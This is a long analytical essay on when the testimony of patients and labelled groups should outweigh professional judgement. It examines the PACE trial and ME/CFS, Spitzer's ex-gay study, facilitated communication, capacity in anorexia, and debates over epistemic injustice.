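Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, found no good reason to change the trial's conclusions. They said the changes to the main outcomes affected only the scoring. They said they had made the changes on statistical advice, before analysing the data and with the approval of the trial's oversight committees, and that a Health Research Authority review had confirmed this. They also argued that separate scores for fatigue and function were easier to interpret than a combined measure.

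They objected that Wilshire and colleagues had used only part of the data, had no clear plan of their own, and had largely set aside the pacing group. They said that the original thresholds for recovery were very high and that there is no agreed definition of recovery. They had tried several definitions, and the results favoured CBT and GET under all of them. They pointed out that even in the reanalysis, recovery was about twice as common with these therapies.

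This is a fair defence of reporting more than one definition, but it doesn't justify leaving out the one they had promised. Sharpe and colleagues preferred their later definitions partly because the rates they gave matched earlier research and their clinical experience, but a definition chosen because it gives the expected rate can't then be used to confirm that rate. *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial* (Wilshire and Kindlon, 2019) describes the underlying disagreement as one between people who treat a protocol as a contract and people who treat it as a preliminary plan.

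The two sides also disagreed about the long-term results. At least two years after patients joined, the four groups reported similar fatigue and function. Sharpe and colleagues replied that comparing the original groups was misleading because many patients in the other two groups had since received CBT or GET. They emphasised that patients originally given these therapies had kept their gains. Wilshire and colleagues also found no difference between the groups among patients who had received no further therapy, but those patients were no longer a random selection. The follow-up therefore cannot show whether the benefit lasted, because the patients who kept their gains might have improved by then without the therapy.

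### Reports of benefit and reports of harm

Patients in the trial knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own progress. The CBT and GET manuals also told them their therapy was effective, and CBT tried to change how they attended to their symptoms. A patient could therefore rate her fatigue lower without being any less ill.

Sharpe and colleagues thought this an unlikely explanation. Patients had answered specific questions months after therapy ended, and before treatment they had rated pacing at least as credible as CBT or GET, yet pacing did worse. This is good evidence against a simple effect of hope or attention. It is weaker evidence against bias that the therapies themselves created, because patients gave their ratings beforehand.

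Measures that relied less on self-rating mostly showed no benefit. After a year, the GET group walked about 30 metres farther in six minutes than the group given medical care alone, but its fitness was no better. None of the therapies reduced the time patients lost from work. Sharpe and colleagues say that other trials have replicated their findings, but patients in such trials usually know which treatment they are getting too, so replication doesn't remove this bias.

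Outside the trial, many patients said that exercise therapy had harmed them. Across 11 surveys by patient organisations, an average of 54% of respondents who had tried some form of graded exercise reported worse health afterwards. *A scoping review of ‘Pacing’ for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* reports that in PACE, physical function worsened in 11% of the GET group, 18% of those who received medical care alone and 25% of the pacing group. However, serious adverse events such as hospital admissions were more common with GET (8%) than with medical care alone (4%).

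Each side trusted the self-reports that supported its position. The investigators relied on patients who said they felt better and doubted the surveys, while their critics did roughly the opposite. Both kinds of report are open to the same biases as surveys of ECT patients. Sharpe and colleagues suggested that therapists outside the trial may have pushed patients too fast. If so, the surveyed patients were right about the treatment they had received.

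### The 2021 guideline

In October 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) replaced a guideline that had recommended both therapies. NICE now tells clinicians not to offer GET, or any exercise programme based on the theory that deconditioning keeps people ill. They may offer CBT to help patients cope with symptoms, but not as a cure. NICE also advises patients to plan their activity to stay within their energy limits, and now requires post-exertional malaise for a diagnosis.

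NICE graded most of the trial evidence as low or very low quality. Patients had rated their own outcomes knowing which treatment they were getting, and many trials, including PACE, had admitted people without checking that they had post-exertional malaise. The guideline committee included people with experience of the illness and considered interviews and surveys in which patients described being harmed by exercise.

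Some specialists rejected the result. Several committee members left before publication, and the dispute led NICE to delay the guideline for two months. In 2023 Peter White, who had led PACE, and about fifty co-authors argued that NICE had marked down good trials by adopting a new definition of the illness. They said it had preferred surveys to trials when judging harm. They also said it had misdescribed GET as a programme of fixed increases, whereas therapists in trials adjusted it to each patient's symptoms, and that it had recommended energy management without trials to support it. NICE defended its methods.

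The specialists were right that surveys cannot show how often GET does harm, and the poor results for pacing in PACE support their complaint about energy management. But NICE did not need an exact rate of harm to stop recommending GET, because the benefits were modest and uncertain and thousands of patients had reported getting worse. Advising patients to stay within their limits is also less likely to cause the harm these patients described, though it might leave some people less active than they could safely be.

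### Exertion, causes and DecodeME

A patient who keeps getting worse a day or two after exertion has strong evidence that the exertion and the relapses are connected, although symptoms fluctuate and she may misjudge a particular relapse. She has no comparable evidence about whether her immune system, her nerves or something else is responsible. Wilshire and colleagues cite laboratory research that supports the connection. When patients in these studies exercised again 24 hours after an initial effort, they showed physical abnormalities that inactive healthy people did not, so unfitness alone cannot explain the abnormalities.

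Sharpe and colleagues deny that PACE implied a psychological cause, noting that similar therapies reduce fatigue in multiple sclerosis. They are right, but this also means that success in the trial would have been poor evidence for the illness-beliefs model. The low recovery rates are somewhat better evidence against the model's strongest form, that patients could get well by changing their beliefs and behaviour.

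Patients, carers and scientists together planned DecodeME, a genetic study of the causes of ME/CFS, and patients helped lead recruitment. Participants posted saliva samples from home, so people who could not leave their beds could take part. The researchers compared the DNA of 15,579 people with ME/CFS with that of 259,909 others. They found eight regions of the genome where certain variants were more common in patients. Three of these regions lie near genes involved in responses to infection, and another matches a known association with chronic pain. The researchers found no evidence that ME/CFS shared causal variants with depression or anxiety in these eight regions.

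Having ME/CFS does not change a person's inherited DNA, so DecodeME (2025) concluded that these signals reflect causes of the illness, not its effects. This makes a purely behavioural explanation less plausible but doesn't rule out a role for behaviour, because genes also influence mood and behaviour. Common genetic variants accounted for only about 9.5% of the variation in susceptibility, and many healthy people carry the same variants. Four of the eight signals also appeared, at a much weaker statistical threshold, in patients from two other research collections. All the people compared were of European ancestry, and the findings are not ready for use in diagnosis or treatment, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Key genetic differences found in people with ME/CFS*.

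Jefferies (2026), in the ME Association notice *Research*, reports a September 2026 preprint that claims seven replicated genetic associations with ME/CFS, using 1,268 patients from the UK Biobank. This is a small sample for such a study, and earlier studies of about 2,000 patients from the same source had found nothing robust. The UK government's *Thousands of ME/CFS patients to benefit from first genomics study* announced £4.75 million for SequenceME, which will read the whole genomes of up to 6,000 patients. These studies may show that some patients' theories about the cause are wrong, but that would not make those patients' reports about exertion less reliable.

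## Cases in which testimony misled or could not settle the matter

Robert Spitzer had removed homosexuality from the DSM partly because he believed what gay people told him about their lives. At the American Psychiatric Association's 1999 meeting, he talked to demonstrators who said they had changed from homosexual to heterosexual. Like most of his colleagues, Spitzer had thought people could resist homosexual behaviour but not change the attraction. He decided to interview people who said they had changed it, and he believed them too. He apologised nine years after publishing the results.

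### People who said therapy had changed them

In *New Study on Sexual Reorientation Therapies*, a talk to the association, Spitzer (2001) explained how he found his 200 participants. "Ex-gay" ministries, religious groups for people who want to overcome homosexual feelings, supplied 43% of them. Another 23% came through NARTH, an organization whose members mostly regarded homosexuality as a treatable developmental disorder. To qualify, people had to say that their attraction had been mainly homosexual before they tried to change it, and that it had since shifted by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale. The shift had to have begun at least five years earlier.

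Spitzer interviewed all the participants himself, by telephone, for about 45 minutes each. He compared the year before they tried to change with the year before the interview. Nearly half said they had once been attracted only to their own sex. By the time of the interview, 17% of the men and 55% of the women said they were attracted only to the other sex. Only 11% of the men and 37% of the women reported no trace of homosexuality on any of his measures. *Can Some Gay Men and Lesbians Change Their Sexual Orientation?* (Spitzer, 2003) concluded that most participants were credible, and that some people therefore do change after therapy.

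Spitzer had chosen people because they said they had changed, so hearing them repeat it in an interview added little. He had also turned away 74 people, most commonly because their behaviour and identity had changed but their attraction had not, so he could not estimate how often therapy works. At the conference where he presented his results, the psychologists Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder reported on people who had tried to change, whether or not they had succeeded. Only 6 of the 202 participants (3%) had achieved what the psychologists called "a heterosexual shift", according to Windy City Times' *Jesus can make you straight* (2001). These participants were also volunteers, so 3% is not a reliable success rate either.

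However, Spitzer claimed only that some people can change, which a hand-picked sample can establish. Evelyn Hooker had used one to show that some gay men were well adjusted. Her judges rated inkblot records without knowing which men were gay, whereas Spitzer had only his participants' word. He admitted in his talk that he had no objective evidence, such as measurements of men's physical arousal.

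Spitzer gave several reasons for believing them anyway. They described their experiences in detail, said the change had been gradual, and rarely claimed the complete change one might expect a liar to claim. But people who attend ex-gay groups hear one another's stories, and could learn that change is supposed to be slow and partial. Spitzer also thought that if nobody had changed, it would be hard to explain why women reported more change than men. Perhaps more of the women had been attracted to men all along. Before trying to change, 53% of the men had never had consensual heterosexual sex, compared with 33% of the women.

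Participants also had strong reasons to say they had changed. Religion was very or extremely important to 93% of them, and 78% had already spoken publicly in favour of trying to change. According to Spitzer, almost all took part mainly to provide evidence that change was possible. About three quarters of the men were married to women. A man who admitted that he still desired men would have contradicted what he had told his church, and perhaps his wife. A man who said he had changed could also have been honestly mistaken, because he was comparing his present feelings with those of about 13 years earlier and might have misremembered how strong the earlier feelings were.

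The journal printed 26 commentaries with the paper, some of them favourable. Byrd, quoted by Mormonr, thought Spitzer had shown that people could change even their fantasies. Beckstead thought Spitzer had shown only that a few people attracted to their own sex can live contentedly in a heterosexual relationship. Another contributor to *Commentaries on the Spitzer Study and Dr. Spitzer's Response* called the sample highly unrepresentative, but said there were other good reasons to think that orientation is not always fixed early in life.

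In 2012 Spitzer wrote to the journal that his critics had been largely right. The fatal flaw, he said, was that "there was no way to determine if the participants' accounts of change were valid". The study could show only how people in such therapy describe their changes, which he called "a not very interesting question". He apologised to gay people for making unproven claims, and to anyone who had wasted time and energy on the therapy because they believed he had proved it worked.

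His apology shows only that he could not tell whether the participants were lying or deceiving themselves. The credibility of testimony like theirs depends on whether the speakers would probably have said the same thing if it were false, given how the researcher found them and what they stood to lose, and on whether anything besides their word supports the claim. Pressure and selection affect almost all testimony to some degree. The gay activists of the 1970s also had a cause, but independent evidence supported their claim.

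Several participants told Spitzer that they wished gay people would acknowledge "that I have a right to change, and that I have". Their word is good evidence that they wanted to change, even if their churches had taught them to want it. It is weaker evidence that their attraction changed, and even weaker evidence that therapy caused the change.

### Facilitated communication

Spitzer at least knew who was speaking, but this is disputed in facilitated communication, where a helper supports a non-speaking person who types or points to letters. According to *Perspective: Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, the helper may hold the person's hand, wrist or elbow, touch their shoulder, or sit beside them. The support is meant to steady their movements and prevent impulsive typing, and the helper should withdraw it as the person becomes more skilled.

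*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* reports that about 30% of autistic people have limited speech, and that most of them never get an effective alternative that uses language. If words typed with a helper are the person's own, anyone who dismisses them is silencing someone who has only just managed to communicate. But believing the words can also silence the person if they are really the helper's, because the family will act on the helper's ideas and may stop looking for other signs of what the person wants.

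An observer can't tell whose words they are by watching the pair at work. A helper can guide someone's hand without meaning to or noticing, much as people at a Ouija board push the pointer and sincerely believe it moved by itself. The content of the messages doesn't settle the question either, because a helper could also have composed an articulate plea for respect.

Researchers can test whether the typed words come from the non-speaking person or the helper by giving the two different information. In a blinded message-passing test, they show the person a picture that the helper cannot see, then ask the person to type what it was. In a more informative version, the person and the helper each see a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes not, and neither can see the other's. Suppose the person sees a key and the helper sees a shoe. If the pair type "key", the word came from the person,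 and if they type "shoe", it came from the helper. Any other answer is inconclusive. The trials in which both see the same picture show whether the pair can do the task at all under test conditions.

The person does not need to be right every time. Suppose there are ten possible pictures, and in each of ten trials the helper sees a different picture from the person. By guessing, the pair would name the person's picture about once on average, and five or more times in only about one test in 600. Typing the right word half the time would therefore be strong evidence that the person is the author.

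Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, acknowledge that most controlled studies, though not all, failed to confirm that the autistic participants wrote the messages. Their case report offers accelerometer recordings of movement as evidence of authorship. Such recordings could show which person starts a movement, but a helper can still steer an arm that someone else has set in motion. The studies that did confirm authorship are a reason to test each pair of participant and helper separately, but they don't justify assuming that a new participant is the one writing.

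In some newer methods, the helper holds up a letterboard and the person points to letters without being touched. *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* says that assisted typing and pointing have enabled some people to graduate from college, and one to publish a best-selling memoir. Practitioners and users say the helper's presence makes it easier to cope with difficulties of movement, attention and self-control. Sceptics suspect that the helper can still give cues, for instance by shifting the board slightly.

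A person who looks for each letter before pointing to it is not just pointing at random, but a cue from the helper could direct the person's eyes as well as their finger. A message-passing test would help to show which of them is choosing the letters, because a helper cannot cue an answer they do not know.

Some defenders object to any testing. They think people should presume that a non-speaking person is competent, and point out that speaking people don't have to prove their words are their own before anyone will listen. Others doubt the results, because they think someone who struggles with attention and movement may do badly in an unfamiliar room with a sceptical stranger, and may be able to write about their feelings but not name pictures on demand.

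These are good reasons to make the tests gentler. The pair could practise beforehand, in a familiar place, and instead of naming pictures the person could tell the helper about something that happened while the helper was out of the room. But nerves can explain only a wrong answer or no answer, not why a person would type the name of a picture that only the helper had seen. A typed message refusing the test does not settle the matter either, because the helper may have written that too.

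Others therefore have to establish whether the words are the person's own before asking about the person's honesty or insight. If a pair fail the test, others should not treat that pair's messages as the non-speaking person's testimony. The person may still understand and have something to say, so others should keep looking for other ways for them to communicate.

### Anorexia and altered values

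Nobody doubts that the words of people with anorexia nervosa are their own. They restrict their food, often dangerously, and intensely fear gaining weight. Many can explain clearly why they refuse treatment.

Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006), in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. The patients also took the MacCAT-T, a standard test of decision-making capacity that assesses whether a patient can understand the medical facts, accept that they apply to her, reason about them and express a choice. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, reports that all ten counted as competent, although two clearly did not accept that the facts applied to them. The others seemed to understand their illness but were not willing to gain weight, and one patient said she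 would rather die.

Capacity is less common in larger samples. A later study by Isis Elzakkers and colleagues tested 70 seriously ill women whose illness had lasted over eight years on average. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports that the MacCAT-T classed most of them, 43, as having full capacity and 25 as having diminished capacity. Clinicians' own judgements produced similar totals.

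Doctors normally accept a refusal of treatment from an adult who passes a test of decision-making capacity, even if the refusal seems unwise. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion and die. In *The Thin End of the Wedge?*, Tarasenko-Struc asks why a woman with anorexia who meets the same standard may not refuse food.

Tan and colleagues answer that the test misses some of the illness's effects. Their patients described changes in their values and sense of who they were. On this view, anorexia can make thinness matter more than anything else while leaving a patient able to reason about how to achieve it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the illness would have changed her reward function and left her planner intact. Tan and colleagues call values that come from a disorder "pathological values" and suggest that doctors may sometimes be justified in overriding them.

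Doctors could dismiss any value they dislike by attributing it to an illness. A psychoanalyst in 1965 could have said that a gay man's wish to stay with his partner came from a disorder. Amanda Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, points out that the label "pathological" comes from the same psychiatric system whose power to override patients is in question. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a related complaint that some assessors treat the diagnosis itself as proof that a patient lacks capacity.

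Tarasenko-Struc adds that a disorder can give someone a value that is harmless or truly their own. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may come to value cleanliness, but this doesn't make them unable to decide about medical treatment. He also imagines a woman who has admired thin women since adolescence and becomes anorexic in early adulthood. When her doctor says she may die within a year without psychotherapy, she accepts the risk because she can't imagine her life without anorexia. Her illness strengthened a value she already had, so it is hard to dismiss that value as foreign to her.

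Doctors cannot avoid the problem by assessing only how patients think. Vollmann (2006) reports in *But I Don't Feel It* that critics regard the competence test's focus on thinking as a normative convention. Deciding that a patient's values are irrelevant to her competence is also a value judgement.

Two narrower proposals would give doctors less freedom to dismiss patients' values. *The ability to value* rejects judging patients by whether their values are correct, and notes that many patients with anorexia have conflicting ones. A woman may want above all to be thin but also not want to die. A doctor who points out the conflict is relying on her values, not his own. But this approach doesn't help with someone like E, who seems to have made up her mind.

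Hawkins wants doctors to ask whether a patient can recognise her own interests about as well as most people can. As Tarasenko-Struc explains her view, a patient who passes the standard test still lacks capacity if she meets two requirements. There must be good evidence that she is making a serious mistake, judged by what she cares about or will come to care about, and she must have a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Tarasenko-Struc objects that a smoker who keeps refusing help to quit might also meet these requirements. The objection has some force, but the first requirement at least calls for evidence about the particular patient. For anorexia, some of that evidence comes from people who have recovered.

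### Asking again after recovery

Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*. All of them thought doctors should override a refusal if necessary to save a patient's life. Many had resisted treatment themselves and were now grateful for it. One said that while ill she would have refused all treatment and kept losing weight until she died, but that she now hated to think others might have left her alone because she said no.

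Several participants said that a wish to accept a high risk of death is usually a product of anorexia rather than the person's true or settled wish. These women were disowning the value itself, which goes further than agreeing afterwards that treatment was necessary, as many psychiatric patients do after a compulsory admission. But most thought that forcing treatment on someone whose life was not in danger would not bring real recovery, and many thought it could do harm.

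Their accounts suggest testing any value that an illness may have produced by asking whether the person still endorses it once the illness has lifted. If a woman still ranks thinness above survival after she has regained weight and can think clearly, she has a much stronger claim that this is what she values. If she is instead horrified by what she used to want, her doctors have reason to give less weight to the same wish in a relapse.

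Some members of online "pro-ana" communities defend anorexia as a choice or a way of life, but their agreement with one another shows little about what they would think after recovering. Members who recover have reason to leave, and those who die can no longer post. Those who remain may be sincere, but most are probably still ill.

Interviews with patients in treatment are selective in the other direction. The researchers recruited all 29 women through treatment centres, and 26 were receiving treatment at the time. Some were still ill, so not all were looking back from recovery. Women who had left treatment because they rejected its aims were much less likely to take part, and the study could not include those who had died.

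Like other psychiatric patients, these women may have learned their account of the illness from the people treating them. The Hastings Center's *Study of women with anorexia nervosa finds inner conflicts* (2011) describes research by some of the same team on women who distinguished an anorexic self from their authentic self. The researchers asked whether this distinction helps people recover. If it does, therapists have good reason to encourage it whether or not it is true, and a recovered patient's use of it is weaker evidence about what she valued before.

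The people Spitzer interviewed raise a more serious difficulty, because they too had come to reject what they used to want and said they were happier. If later endorsement were enough, their accounts would show that their homosexual desires had never really been theirs. A treatment that changes what people value may also lead them to approve of the change, whichever direction it went in.

Anorexia differs from Spitzer's case partly because there is evidence besides the patients' word that the illness affects judgement. Starvation impairs concentration, and in Elzakkers's study the patients with lower body weight tended to make decisions less well. Doctors can also measure whether a patient has regained weight, whereas Spitzer could not measure whether anyone's attraction had changed. These facts give some reason to trust what a patient with anorexia says later. But they are better evidence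 that starvation impairs thinking than that it replaces a person's values, and E valued thinness before she was ill.

Doctors also must decide before they know what the patient will say later. One participant proposed that doctors treat a dying patient only "until you can make the decision". This would keep the patient alive to be asked again, and according to figures Tarasenko-Struc cites, most people with anorexia recover within five years. The proposal offers much less to a woman who has been ill for twenty years and has been force-fed several times. She may never recover, and doctors who keep waiting for her later opinion could override her for the rest of her life.

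## What the cases share, and the arguments for and against deference

People were sincere in almost every claim about their own lives that later proved wrong or impossible to verify. Most of those who told Spitzer that therapy had changed them seem to have meant it, as do patients with anorexia who say they would rather die than gain weight. Sincerity therefore does not show which testimony held up and which misled. Other features are better guides, including what other evidence there was and who stood to be hurt.

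| Case | What people claimed | Independent evidence | Who bore any harm | What remains of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Gay people can be well and content | Experts could not tell gay men's test records from other men's | Gay people, from stigma and treatment | Nothing in the DSM |
| Asexuality | Lacking sexual attraction is not a dysfunction | Physiological and other differences from people diagnosed with low desire | Asexual people, from needless treatment | Low-desire diagnoses, with an exemption for those who call themselves asexual |
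| Fetishism and consensual sadomasochism | The practices are harmless between willing adults | Community studies found no link with poor functioning | Participants, in dangerous practices | Diagnosis only with distress, impairment or danger |
| Gender incongruence | It is not a mental disorder | Rejection and violence predicted distress in a clinic sample | Transgender people, from distress and rejection | A health condition in the ICD, a mental disorder in the DSM |
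| Autism | It is a difference, and stimming helps | Autistic adults passed on stories about as well as others | Autistic people, and sometimes carers | Still a disorder, with criteria that recognise masking |
| Compulsory admission | "I did not need to be in hospital" | Little beyond patients' later opinions, which were divided | Patients, from illness or coercion | Diagnoses and legal powers |
| Electroconvulsive therapy | It can erase memories for good | Memory tests before and after treatment | Patients who lost memories | Doctors still use it, for severe illness |
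| Physical disability | A disabled life can be a good one | Dialysis patients' moods, recorded through the day | Disabled people, when officials undervalue their lives | Many doctors still hold it |
| ME/CFS | Exertion makes the illness worse | Abnormal results when patients exercised on two successive days | Patients whom exercise therapy made worse | England's guideline has dropped graded exercise |
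| "Ex-gay" therapy | Therapy changed our attraction | None | People who tried the therapy in vain | Doubt about the claim stands |
| Facilitated communication | The typed words are the person's own | Most controlled tests pointed to the helper | Non-speaking people, if a helper's words replace theirs | Doubt stands unless a pair passes a test |
| Anorexia | Refusing food expresses my values | Many pass capacity tests, but starvation impairs thinking | Patients, some of whom die | Doctors may still override a refusal |

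### What went with the reversals that held

The claims that held up best were ones that others could check without taking the speaker's word. Hooker's judges did not know who was gay, and ECT patients' scores on memory tests did not depend on how confident they were. Facilitated communication was just as easy to check, and it mostly failed. That failure is part of the reason to value such checks, since we would learn nothing from a test that every group passed.

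This is somewhat circular, since independent evidence is part of why people call a reversal sound. Whether a conclusion survives later research is a somewhat better standard. The removal of homosexuality from the DSM has lasted for more than fifty years, and memory tests confirmed ECT patients' complaints after psychiatrists had played them down. But Spitzer disowned his conclusions about "ex-gay" therapy after nine years, and a larger version of the experiment that seemed to confirm Milton's account of autistic communication did not reproduce the result five years later.

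The claims that held up were also narrower than the slogans that accompanied them. Gay activists could make their case without showing that all gay people were well, and ME/CFS patients could report that exertion made them worse without knowing why. The "ex-gay" witnesses claimed more, because they also said what had caused their change.

Labels were also easier to overturn when the evidence for them was weak. Psychiatrists had generalised from gay patients to all gay people, and healthy people had guessed what dialysis would feel like. By contrast, doctors have some evidence that mania and starvation distort judgement, so a patient's denial has more evidence against it.

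Who bears the harm also matters, though less consistently. It explains why a contented masochist can avoid a diagnosis and a contented voyeur cannot. But doctors still overrule patients with anorexia, who mainly endanger themselves, because they may die and the illness may partly determine their choices.

### Remembered cases and mixed causes

These cases don't show how often labelled groups turn out to be right. Suppose that a hundred groups dispute what experts say about them and ten are correct. People will probably remember those ten and forget most of the other ninety. Anyone who studied only the remembered groups would conclude that the experts are usually wrong, when they were right nine times in ten.

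The bias can also run the other way, because some groups may have been right but never organised, being too few, too frightened or unable to speak, and nobody remembers them either. So the remembered cases show that labelled people sometimes know better than the professionals, but they give no starting estimate of how likely the next group that complains is to be right.

It is also hard to say how much the testimony itself achieved. Gay speakers reached the psychiatrists because protesters had broken up their meetings. A new civil rights law helped disabled people, freedom of information law helped Matthees, and Tomes attributes much of psychiatric patients' influence to officials' need to save money. Even the quieter asexual and autistic campaigns do not show the effect of argument and evidence alone, because they lobbied an association that had learned from earlier protests to expect campaigners.

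Even when a consultation is official, outsiders can learn little about what it changed. The American Psychiatric Association received about 13,000 public comments on its drafts of the DSM-5. Gagné-Julien and Friesen (2026) point out in *Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision Process?* that outsiders cannot read those comments, find out how many came from patients or, with a few exceptions, tell whether the committees took them seriously. One exception is the group on obsessive-compulsive disorders, because two of its members, Stein and Phillips (2013), described their experience with the public's input in *Patient advocacy and DSM-5*. Patients had written in support of that group's proposals, so even there it is unclear whether their comments changed anything.

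### Prejudice and the discounted witness

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the best-known argument for giving such speakers more credence in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). On her account, a hearer commits testimonial injustice when prejudice leads him to believe a speaker less than he should. He wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things, and he loses whatever she could have told him. The hearer may do this unintentionally. One of Fricker's examples is an openly feminist woman who still takes women candidates less seriously without noticing.

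Fricker also described hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, women found it hard to get others to see what was wrong with certain behaviour at work. Megan Carroll had a milder version of this difficulty until she learned how much the word "asexuality" covered.

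Carel and Kidd apply both ideas to illness in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2014). One of them watched a doctor stitching a woman who had just given birth. Nobody in the room could judge the woman's pain better than she could, but when she told the doctor that it really hurt and asked whether he was using anaesthetic, he answered that there was no need, as he had nearly finished.

Carel and Kidd describe several ways a doctor can discount what a patient says. He may ignore it, listen kindly without treating it as information, or decide that it is irrelevant or badly put. Or he may accept her as a useful source of facts but keep the interpretation for himself. This last approach can be fair, since a patient can be right about her symptoms and wrong about their cause.

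Carel and Kidd's own examples show that doctors can also believe patients too readily. They contrast ME/CFS patients, whom many doctors have disbelieved, with people with Munchausen syndrome, who fake or induce symptoms for complicated psychological reasons. Doctors usually believe people with Munchausen syndrome at first, on the reasonable assumption that nobody seeks treatment without being ill, and begin to doubt them only after repeated visits or when their records contradict their story. Telling doctors always to believe patients would help those with ME/CFS, but doctors would also be deceived more often by faked or induced symptoms. Carel and Kidd take their ME/CFS examples from interviews in a documentary film, so the examples show that such disbelief happens but not how often.

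They recommend something closer to consultation than to deference. They praise Kingston General Hospital in Ontario, which was redesigned with patients' help after financial failure and many complaints. The hospital must consult a patient on every decision or explain why it did not. Staff can still disagree with what the patient says.

A bolder argument comes from standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy. Its proponents argue that what people know depends partly on their place in society, that people in subordinate positions have advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and that research should take account of this. The gay psychiatrists of 1972, for example, knew that gay people could work as psychiatrists and why their colleagues had never found this out. An equally intelligent heterosexual psychiatrist could easily have missed both facts.

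Gagné-Julien and Friesen apply this argument to the DSM. Someone who has lived with a diagnosis may notice what professionals take for granted, such as that hearing voices is a symptom even when the voices are helpful. They think this insight comes from reflecting critically on the experience, often with others in the same position, and not from the diagnosis alone. Chamberlin and other former patients did this when they compared their life stories.

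This qualification makes the argument more plausible, but people who reflect together can also confirm one another's mistakes. Members of "ex-gay" groups, for example, also compared their life stories. A shared interpretation deserves more weight when the group's members disagreed about it at first, or when they could have found out that it was wrong.

### When a report deserves less belief

Three American doctors, Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), reply most directly to these arguments in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*. They accept that doctors should never discount what a patient says because of her race or sex, which have nothing to do with whether she is in pain. But they argue that a psychiatric diagnosis is different, because some disorders affect what a person is able to know, and that psychiatrists who ignored this would be ignoring evidence.

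Kious and colleagues imagine a depressed man in an emergency department who denies having tried to kill himself. His blood contains a nearly toxic level of a common painkiller, and there are marks around his neck. A doctor who took him at his word might send him home to die. Another imagined patient says he is Elon Musk's son. His psychiatrist will doubt this at first, but will interview him again, ring his relatives and look up his records. If the claim is true, the psychiatrist will probably find out. Kious and colleagues think critics overlook this process and write as if a doctor had to decide once and for all whether to believe a patient.

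Both examples are persuasive, but neither depends much on the diagnosis. A doctor would doubt the first man because of the blood test, and would doubt anyone who claimed to be a billionaire's unknown son. A better test of Kious and colleagues' argument is a case they take from their critics, in which doctors dismissed as a delusion a young woman's fear that her partner would leave her. She had psychosis, but she was right about her partner. Kious and colleagues suspect that the mistake was understandable, because she was ill and her claim was improbable. But people often leave their partners, and a serious illness hardly makes that less likely. If her doctors doubted her only because of the diagnosis, they gave it too much weight on this question.

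The two sides are closer in principle than they sound. *Testimonial injustice* refers only to doubt that comes from prejudice, and *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* points out that doubt based on reasonable concerns about the testimony does not count. Fricker could therefore agree about the man in the emergency department. The two sides still disagree about how often psychiatrists' doubts are reasonable.

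Neither side has measured that. Kious and colleagues rightly complain that their critics argue from a handful of cases without showing that these are typical. But they also rely on a small sample, drawn from colleagues, when they say they know of no psychiatrist who distrusts everything a deluded patient says. *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists* (Kidd, Spencer and Harris, 2023) defends the relevance of Fricker's idea, and other critics have added that the injustice may be more common than psychiatrists can see from their position.

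Kious and colleagues also worry that doctors who are afraid of appearing unjust may pretend to believe everything their patients say, which does nothing for the patients. This is a good objection to a rule of automatic belief, but a weaker one to a rule like Kingston's.

### How well people know their own reasons

Healthy people's testimony is also open to doubt. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that healthy people are often wrong about why they do things. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Someone may not notice what influenced her, may not notice that her behaviour changed, or may notice both without realising that one caused the other.

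People still answer when asked why. According to the abstract quoted in *The limits of introspection*, their answers rest on "implicit" theories about what causes what. A woman who slept badly because her room was warm may blame the coffee she drank at four o'clock. She inferred this, rather than observing it, from the facts that she drank coffee and that coffee keeps people awake. A stranger who knew both facts would have blamed the coffee too.

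If most explanations work like this, a person's account of her own motives adds little to what an outsider could guess. The psychologists' argument counts directly against claims about causes, such as "therapy changed me" or "I rock because of the noise". It does not count in the same way against "I feel calmer" or "I want to stop", because it is about the processes behind a feeling or a wish, and people can be aware of the results of a process they cannot observe.

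Nisbett and Wilson said that one could ignore any argument based on introspection, which other psychologists thought much too strong. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes they meant. The critics also reanalysed one of the experiments by Nisbett's group and found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. They suggested asking when people know their own reasons, rather than whether they ever do.

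People can learn about causes without introspection. An ME/CFS patient who notices that her relapses follow exertion relies on memory and comparison, much as a doctor using notes would.

Experts can also misjudge their own reasoning. A psychiatrist may say he rejected a patient's account because of her symptoms, but prejudice may have influenced him without his noticing. Evidence that people misjudge their motives therefore weakens both patients' and professionals' explanations of why they acted or believed as they did, but it gives no general reason to prefer the professional's account.

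### Who gets into the room

Someone with good reason to defer to a group has to find a person in it to defer to. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a conversation with Helen, a journalist who had given up a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. She offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he was a philosophy professor who had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably would not have been on the phone.

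Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to the habit of applying them by deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be present. People reach a newsroom, a university or a government committee through schools, immigration rules and job interviews, which filter out most of the people whom an injustice has hurt worst. Those who get through are therefore likely to be unrepresentative in the respects that matter. Deferring to them can lead to what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda. He grants that such deference may still be better than listening to no one from the group.

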